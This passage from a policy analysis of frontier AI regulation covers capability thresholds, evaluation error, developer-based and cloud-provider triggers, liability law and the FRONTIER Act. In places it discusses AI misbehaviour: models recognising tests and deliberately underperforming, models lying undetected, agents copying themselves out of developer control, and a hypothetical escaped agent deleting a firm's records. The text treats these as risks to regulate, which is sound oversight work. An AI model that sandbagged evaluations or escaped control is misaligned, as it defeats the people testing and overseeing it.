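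On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation. It also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

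### Why contracts are a weak substitute

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about democracy, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a software company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

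Yet an "all lawful uses" clause, which the Pentagon preferred, protects people only as well as the law does. If Congress had banned mass surveillance with AI, that clause would have included Anthropic's limit on it. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is also less unusual than the dispute suggests, because manufacturers often state that a product is unfit for some purpose. A chatbot maker can say that its product is unfit for medical diagnosis without being accused of trying to control how hospitals operate.

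Contract terms have practical weaknesses. Each contract covers only one supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract, so they normally can't sue to enforce it. A supplier that needs the business can also agree to drop a limit.

### Whether the exemptions are justified

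Governments have good reasons to treat military AI separately. A public register of military systems or a detailed incident report could show an enemy where a system fails. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have their own systems of accountability through military courts, ministers and legislative committees. The EU's power to legislate in this area is also limited, because its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

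The argument from competence is the strongest, but it explains only why the EU didn't act and doesn't justify inaction by France or Germany. The need for secrecy justifies keeping reports confidential, but it doesn't justify having no reports. In Britain, for example, independent judicial commissioners review the most intrusive surveillance warrants in secret before they take effect. Separate accountability also depends on reporting, because a legislative committee can question a minister about a model only if it knows that the model exists and how it performed in tests.

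A narrower exemption would drop public disclosure but still require testing before a system is used. Inspectors with security clearances could check the results and report to the legislature in private. These requirements would sometimes delay a system that soldiers needed urgently, so the law would need a waiver like the one in the Pentagon's directive, preferably with a time limit and a review afterwards.

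The European exclusions are deliberate and will remain unless policymakers change their minds. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons because a few states have blocked one that most states want. Weapons reviews are already required, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they work.

AI surveillance based on purchased data comes closest to a true gap, since American privacy law developed when nobody could analyse so many records at once. Even here, Congress knows about the problem. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

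## Laws triggered by what a model can do

Lawmakers mostly worry about whether a model can help someone cause serious harm, and they use training compute, a stated purpose and a sale in the EU as stand-ins for that ability. A law could instead set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which duties apply. The same threshold would apply to efficient models, models used only in-house and free downloads. The main difficulty is measuring the ability well enough to base a legal duty on it.

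### How a capability trigger works

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent AI-assisted attacks on water supplies. It would have to settle five things:

1. **The path to harm.** A small criminal group breaks into a water company's control system and stops the pumps.
2. **The ability that makes this feasible.** The group has no expert, so the model must find and exploit an unknown flaw in industrial software with little human help.
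3. **The level.** The legislature might choose success on half of a set of tasks that would each take a specialist several days.
4. **The test.** The rules must specify the tasks, the model's tools, the number of attempts, and how hard testers must work to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation.
5. **The duty.** A developer whose model reaches the level might have to notify an authority, protect the weights better or delay release.

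Most existing rules leave out the third and fourth items. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current thresholds as largely qualitative. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing or verification in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only six were in binding law. Provisions that called for safety testing usually set no benchmark and did not define a failing result, so a developer could hardly fail the test.

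### The EU's power to designate a model

Among binding laws, the AI Act comes closest to having a capability trigger. In the European Commission's current online text, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk under *Article 51* if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable tools such as benchmarks. Training compute above 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. As worded, this duty applies even if the model took much less compute to train.

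The developer of an efficient model might not know that it had this duty, because Article 51 gives no benchmark score. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition ranks a model against others instead of measuring its danger, a model that could do everything that alarmed regulators last year might not qualify this year if the most advanced models have improved.

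The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model that meets the main test. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision. The first four, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Only the fifth, results on benchmarks and evaluations, is mainly about how well the model performs. The last two are its reach among businesses and its number of registered users.

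The 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example falls below the EU's compute threshold, but the Commission could still designate it if it matched the leading models on benchmarks. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. This power to designate is the best answer in current law to the problem of efficient models, but the Commission has to notice the model first, and the power doesn't help with specialised biological models.

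### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The EU code of practice is more specific than the Act about method. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do, but each developer chooses its own tiers. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and must not go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to set their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities.

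Both borrow from policies that AI companies had already written. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Sixteen developers promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish such policies.

Anthropic wrote the first such policy in 2023 and promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but it is a reason to legislate, and Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every frontier developer's safety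 case.

The policy's thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. One covers systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons, without defining "significantly". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 25 percent for defining its thresholds in numbers, because only the one on accelerating AI research was reasonably precise.

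Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

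In September, Google added lower, tracked levels beneath some of its "critical capability levels", according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). A lower level gives some warning before a model reaches the critical level above it. A week later, Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

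| Version | What triggers action | What follows | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models, or designation | Systemic-risk duties | Law |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers chosen by the developer | No release or further development if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Thresholds chosen by a large developer | Whatever its published framework promises | Law, with penalties for breaking the framework |
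| Anthropic | Weapons help, sabotage risk, automated research | Safeguards, risk reports, sometimes outside review | Promise |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels | Safeguards before deployment or during development | Promise |
| Google | Critical and tracked levels | Stronger security and other safeguards | Promise |

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI each address the law in a document separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers both California and the EU, and OpenAI (2026) describes the company's internal practices as going beyond what the law requires. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may therefore carry no penalty under SB 53, though a company that broke it could still face a claim for misleading the public.

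### Bans on abilities and bans on conduct

A government can also ban a capability outright. Of the 127 bans that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern how someone uses a system, 24 concern what it can do, and 13 concern a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Nineteen of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India.

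None of the 127 specifies a level of ability at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. The study left out defence and national-security rules, which may include some bans on these subjects.

Even when governments worry about the same danger, they describe it differently. On loss of control, for example, an Emirati ethics document rules out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for a real-time kill switch and limits on self-replication, and India asks for human approval of critical actions. A developer could test a model for self-replication, but whether a person approves critical actions depends on how the customer sets up the system.

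Legislatures have reason to prefer bans on conduct, because courts know how to judge what a person did and the ban doesn't stop anyone from using the same ability for good. But an authority can enforce a ban on attacking water supplies only after someone has tried, whereas it can test a model for an ability before release.

### A worked example of measurement error

Suppose the water-supply test has a threshold of 50 percent. The developer's model solves 16 of 40 tasks, or 40 percent. The model appears to have passed, because its score is below the threshold.

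But 40 tasks are a small sample of the tasks testers could have chosen, so the measured success rate is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 55 percent, which means the model's true success rate may be above the threshold. Whether the developer has any duties depends on how the law treats this uncertainty.

| Decision rule | Tasks solved for the law to apply | Result for 16 of 40 | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 55% | Chance of covering a model with a true rate of 40% |
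|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority must show that the rate is above 50% | 27 or more | Not covered | 92% | Under 0.1% |
| The best estimate decides | 20 or more | Not covered | 21% | 13% |
| The developer must show that the rate is below 50% | 14 or more | Covered | Under 1% | 79% |

The top rule protects developers but leaves nearly all the risk with the public, while the bottom rule protects the public but would burden many developers whose models are below the threshold. Statistics can't settle which rule is right, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to impose an unnecessary duty.

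For an ability that could cut off a city's water, the developer should have to show that its model is below the threshold. It can then reduce its burden by running a bigger test. If the model solved 160 of 400 tasks, the interval would narrow to between 35 and 45 percent, clearly below the threshold. With 400 tasks, the strictest rule would wrongly cover a model with a true rate of 40 percent only about 2 percent of the time. If the authority had to prove its case instead, the developer would have an incentive to run a small test, which rarely proves anything.

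The interval accounts only for the luck of which tasks the testers picked. It doesn't account for elicitation. If a model has a 40 percent chance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

The real gain would be smaller, because some tasks are too hard for the model however often it tries. Still, the same model could fall below the threshold with one attempt and above it with three. A 50 percent threshold is therefore ambiguous unless the law also fixes the number of attempts.

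### What tests can miss, and what can be done about it

Testers can measure an ability only once a model has it. By then the weights exist, so someone could steal them, and staff may already be using the model. Compute is useful as a first filter because it gives a regulator time to ask for tests during training. A law can also use forecasts. The EU, for example, requires a developer to give notice when it learns that its model will meet the capability condition. Forecasts are less reliable than tests, so they are better suited to triggering preparation than to triggering a ban.

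Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of seriously understating the models' abilities was low. A law could set a minimum standard of elicitation and require new tests when better techniques appear. A safety margin would also help. If lawmakers were worried about models that succeed at a dangerous task 50 percent of the time, they could set the trigger at 35 percent.

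However, frequent tests can be rushed. Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six because rushing had led to worse elicitation of the models' capabilities. Six months may now be too long for models that improve this quickly, and a better rule would also require a test after any major change.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the same problem in its assessment of weapons risks. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because a model that deliberately underperforms on 40 tasks can do the same on 400. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, compare the results with records of ordinary use, or train the model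 further on the tasks to see whether its score jumps. None of these methods is certain to work, so a low score from a model that can recognise tests is weaker evidence than its confidence interval suggests.

Developers also have an interest in the result. Of the 136 provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined, 90 allow or require self-assessment, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Outside evaluators are the natural remedy, but they need access and the freedom to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers advance. The concern is legitimate, but a regulator bound by confidentiality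 could have read the full version.

Who pays the evaluator also matters. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) compares private AI testers to credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that issued them. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail. An authority could also choose the evaluator and bill the developer.

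Finally, testers won't look for an ability that nobody has thought of. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* points out that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Even if testers know to look for lying, a model that never lies in 100 independent tests could still lie up to 3 percent of the time, which would mean 30,000 lies in a million similar conversations.

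Some dangers also fall between the categories on a company's list. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) found no explicit trigger in company policies for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself any further. Monitoring after release, broad duties to report incidents and a power like the Commission's to designate individual models can all help with unexpected dangers, but only after something has gone wrong or someone has noticed a warning sign. That is a good reason not to let a list of capabilities replace every other trigger.

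### Testing in two stages

A law could combine these remedies by using compute to decide which developers must test their models and the test results to decide which developers have further duties. Developers would report any general-purpose model that exceeded a fairly low compute threshold or came close to the leading models on benchmarks. They would then run a short standard test. In the water-supply example, a model that solved 13 or fewer of the 40 tasks would need nothing more until its next major change. A model that solved 14 or more would go to an outside evaluator, who would run the 400-task test with the model's safeguards removed.

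This would keep costs low for most developers, since only models with high or uncertain results would need the expensive test. It would also make a low compute threshold more acceptable, because crossing it would trigger a short test rather than the full set of duties.

The scheme would still need a separate way to cover specialised models. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in its field despite poor scores on general benchmarks. The scheme would also need honest reports of the short test's results, so the authority should repeat some of the tests at random.

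### Regulating only marked leaps

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier would use capability triggers much more sparingly. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, he proposes concentrating regulation on abilities that let people do harm that was previously impossible, or possible only for a few well-funded groups. Help with biological weapons would qualify, but deepfakes would not, because he regards them as a more convincing form of older deception. Existing law would cover what he calls "boring AI", such as tutoring and scheduling software.

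This is a sensible way for a legislature to choose its priorities, and it would spare small companies a lot of paperwork. It is much less useful as a legal test, because developers have to know whether a statute applies to them. Frazier argues that AI's ability to infer private facts from scattered data is a true leap, but concedes that reasonable people might disagree. He therefore treats the idea as a guide for debate rather than a rigid classification.

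How often companies release models also affects whether progress looks like a leap. Moonshot's released models improved by nearly 48 points on the company's hacking test in about three months. If Moonshot had released four models in that time, each 12 points better than the last, perhaps none would have seemed a marked leap. A law triggered by a fixed level of capability would cover the final model in either case.

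The approach can also be too broad. For example, Frazier would require supervised access to systems that can predict how proteins fold, including AlphaFold, which scientists use every day for harmless research.

### Defining recursive self-improvement

The hardest ability to define may be recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, so each generation speeds up the next. Some proposals would pause or ban it. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Developers already use agents this way, so banning all such work would stop much of their research, but a ban limited to fully autonomous improvement might apply too late.

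One approach is to measure the speed of progress. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

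The arithmetic is clear, but it depends on uncertain inputs. Someone has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without automated research, and then separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and more chips. Anthropic also had to clarify the definition in April 2026 because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is different. A legislature usually can't correct its wording within a few weeks, as a company can.

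Experts with unusually good access have struggled to apply the test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

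Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But the difference could decide whether a duty applies. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. A finding about future models might not trigger that requirement. A statute would have to specify whether a duty depends on a single model or on the company as a whole.

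A law could instead be based on how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) reports that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic accepts that the line between AI-led work and collaboration is subjective. If a legal duty began at 50 percent, a company could stay below that threshold by having an engineer approve a few more steps.

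Regulating a particular act avoids some of these difficulties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A regulator would need to determine only when the developer began using the model for that work, not whether progress had doubled.

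Lawmakers would still have to define the work, or Lorica's question about the coding agent would come up again. A list of permissions would be clearer than a general phrase. It could include starting large training runs, changing training code, producing training data and grading a successor model, all of which a company's computer systems can log. The law would also have to require tests of what the model does with those permissions during the wait, because a delay alone wouldn't make the model safer.

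## Laws aimed at developers and cloud providers, and general liability

A law triggered by dangerous capabilities gives a developer a reason not to look for them, because finding one brings new duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises this objection and proposes a trigger based on the developer instead. Duties would start when a company spent enough on AI research, regardless of any one model's features.

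### How a developer-based trigger works

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company can get this figure from its accounts, without having to work out whether a failed training run or a synthetic dataset counts towards a compute total.

The duties would then apply to the company's risky activities as a whole. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign rival could steal and use to build a powerful model. A new employee might sabotage the company's monitoring, or managers might quietly abolish a safety committee. Rules about a model's features would not cover any of these risks. They also might not cover risks that arise when models work together. For example, a capable agent with no special knowledge of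 biology could consult a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an AI company that keeps changing its models and uses them to build their successors is more like a bank than a drug company. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates each drug. A failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of banking law regulates the bank itself.

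A law aimed at developers also doesn't need to define a "new" model. It could require a company to report at regular intervals on any major capability it has found in the models it is training, storing or running, and to report separately before any decision that would greatly increase the risk. Such a law would have covered the 2026 Claude models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

### Which developers the trigger misses

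The state frontier laws set a compute threshold for the basic duties and a revenue threshold for the heavier ones. The main AI safety bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. To count as "large" under the bill, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The table applies the three tests to four invented developers.

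| Developer | California SB 53 | $1 billion spending test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: $10 billion revenue and $15 billion AI spending a year, one model above 10²⁶ | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| Investor-funded laboratory: no revenue, $2 billion spending a year, one model above 10²⁶ | Basic duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| Efficient developer: $800 million revenue and $1.5 billion spending a year, every model below 10²⁶ | None | All duties | None |
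| University group with a small biological design model | None | None | None |

Spending is a better test than revenue for a company that keeps its models in-house, because the company still has to pay for chips and staff. Revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford to comply.

A company could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that officials would easily notice such a split.

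They have no comparable answer for the university group. They concede that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law aimed at the largest developers would not be enough. They would rather invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure than strictly limit who may possess such models, because such limits would threaten personal liberty. A government laboratory is another difficult case, because American courts often assume that a general statute doesn't bind the government unless its text clearly includes it.

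### California's first year under SB 53

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices because they know most about their models. The law also makes them disclose the evidence, and government bodies are then supposed to check their claims.

California has had more success getting developers to disclose safety information than checking it. The largest developers have published safety frameworks, but the state still can't test their confidential summaries, and its officials saw no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can't yet judge the rest of the law's record because the state won't start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

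According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), SB 53 doesn't let officials prohibit a release or order an independent audit, and no state agency exists mainly to regulate frontier AI. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two laws on auditors that California has since passed. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

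Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to develop better evaluators, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. Several contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, but none of these recommendations obviously favours the companies.

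*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for letting developers choose their own methods, but not for preventing officials from checking the results.

### Sharing confidential reports between states

From January 2027, three states will receive separate confidential reports from many of the same companies. If one developer told California about an escaped agent and another told New York about a similar case, both states might miss the pattern.

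California can pass an incident report to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It is unclear whether these include agencies in other states. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York could do this fairly easily because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services.

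Every extra recipient increases the risk of a leak. A state with broad public-records laws might also have to release a report that California had kept confidential. States would therefore need matching confidentiality rules before sharing anything sensitive.

### Duties on cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which can notice a large training run before the model exists. A law that made use of this would have four steps:

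1. **Identify the customer.** Before renting out a large cluster, the provider checks who the customer is, who owns it and who is paying.
2. **Record large jobs.** The provider keeps a record of how many chips the customer used and for how long.
3. **Report.** If the total passes a threshold, the provider tells an authority.
4. **Suspend.** If the authority finds a serious danger or a false identity, it orders the provider to cut off access.

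Suppose a customer books 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. At 40 percent of its peak speed, each chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day:

5,000 × 60 × (3.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 10²⁵

The provider can therefore tell from the booking alone that the job could reach the EU's threshold. It can't tell whether the customer is training a language model or simulating the climate, so the authority would have to ask. If the customer booked half the chips from another company, each provider would see only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The reporting threshold would have to be low enough for the authority to receive both reports and add the operations.

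California nearly required cloud companies to check their customers. SB 1047 included such checks, which critics opposed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and SB 53 left them out. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large models. It had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order on which the training reports were based. The FRONTIER Act contains no duty to check cloud customers. The November 2026 export rule makes suppliers and data-centre operators look at who their customers are, but only to find those with links to China and a few other countries.

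Customer checks would require cloud companies to collect identity documents and payment details, which hackers might steal and a government could use to watch researchers it disliked. Checking only customers who rent large amounts of computing would limit the harm to privacy, since almost no individual rents thousands of chips. The checks could also give Amazon, Google and Microsoft useful information about customers whose models compete with their own, so the law should forbid them to use it for anything except the checks.

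Checks on cloud customers wouldn't cover a developer that owned its chips. Regulators can find the largest American companies without a cloud provider's help, so this gap matters more for a foreign state with its own data centres, or for someone who runs a downloaded model on a few private machines. Chip sellers could keep a register of large purchases, but chips get resold, and a register wouldn't show how their owners used them.

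### Negligence, nuisance and consumer law

General liability law applies to AI without any compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and deletes an accounting firm's records. To win a negligence claim, the firm must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American common law already includes a duty of reasonable care.

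Proving a lack of care would be easier if the developer had ignored its own safety framework or common industry practice. But many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a shop that lost a week's sales because the attack disabled its payment company might get nothing.

Nuisance and consumer-protection law sometimes let a state win a remedy without an injured plaintiff, as California hopes to do in its suit against OpenAI. American product law can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but courts have long disagreed over whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's product-liability claims against Character.AI go ahead. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

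### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

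The directive also makes it easier to sue a foreign developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A company that supplies a defective model for use in another company's product can be liable as a component manufacturer.

But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If the escaped agent deleted a family's photographs along with the accounting firm's records, the family could claim under the directive but the firm couldn't. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. An internal research model in California could therefore fall outside the directive for much the same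 reason that it may fall outside the AI Act.

A separate EU proposal would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims by businesses. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend mostly on national law.

### What liability cannot do

Liability deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion:

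- Expected cost to society: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion
- Expected cost to the developer: 1% × $20 billion = $200 million

A safety measure that removed the risk for $1 billion would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the developer five times the liability it avoided. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because insurers would charge careless companies more. Lorica doubts that insurers could set a sensible price for risks with so little historical data. Insurers would probably also cap their payouts far below $500 billion.

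Victims must also find out who harmed them. An attacker could use one company's model to find a flaw, another's to write the attack, and an altered copy of a downloaded model to run it. Even if investigators recovered the code, they might not learn which model had made the attack possible.

People also cannot claim damages until harm has occurred. A court can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm, but someone must first know about the activity and persuade the court that harm is likely. Outsiders rarely know enough about an unreleased model to do that.

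### The view that existing law is enough

Some people would nevertheless rely mainly on liability and older sector laws. Lorica prefers to regulate AI applications through existing law in each industry and is cautious about new rules. There is a good case for this view. Courts can apply a standard of reasonable care to technology that legislators did not foresee, whereas a compute threshold may be out of date within two years. This approach also spares careful companies from filing reports about harms that never happen. New duties can favour large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers.

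Existing law is a good default for ordinary AI products, whose harms are frequent but limited, such as a customer-service bot giving people the wrong refund. It is a poor substitute for inspecting frontier developers, because compensation would come too late after an attack that might happen once and kill thousands. Lorica accepts part of this argument and would support security rules for training, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and independent evaluators with real access.

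### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive reports and license evaluators. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there.

Its definition of a critical safety incident is much better than California's because a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. The July break-in and Anthropic's four cases would probably have qualified if the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer, large or small, could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to report.

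The strictest rules apply to "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each must hire a licensed evaluator that reports to the government at least every six months. The evaluator judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the developer's safeguards.

The bill is less clear about what happens after a bad report. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on the plan. The bill sets no direct penalty for rejecting the recommendations, but the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's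 safety practices to be adequate. This is slightly too harsh on the FRONTIER Act, but only the Under Secretary's future rules could fully answer the criticism.

Evaluators would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Few might take the work without some protection. But such broad immunity removes a reason to be careful, so the quality of the assessments would depend heavily on whether the government was willing to revoke licences.

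### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
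|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Frontier developers and their models |
| Power to block a model | Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order, subject to later court review | Commerce must ask a federal court |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Similar harm, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
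| Evaluators | Licensed by Commerce under binding standards | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State laws | Displaces state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of letting the release go ahead. Self-certified evaluators might also compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding review. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than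 the FRONTIER Act's.

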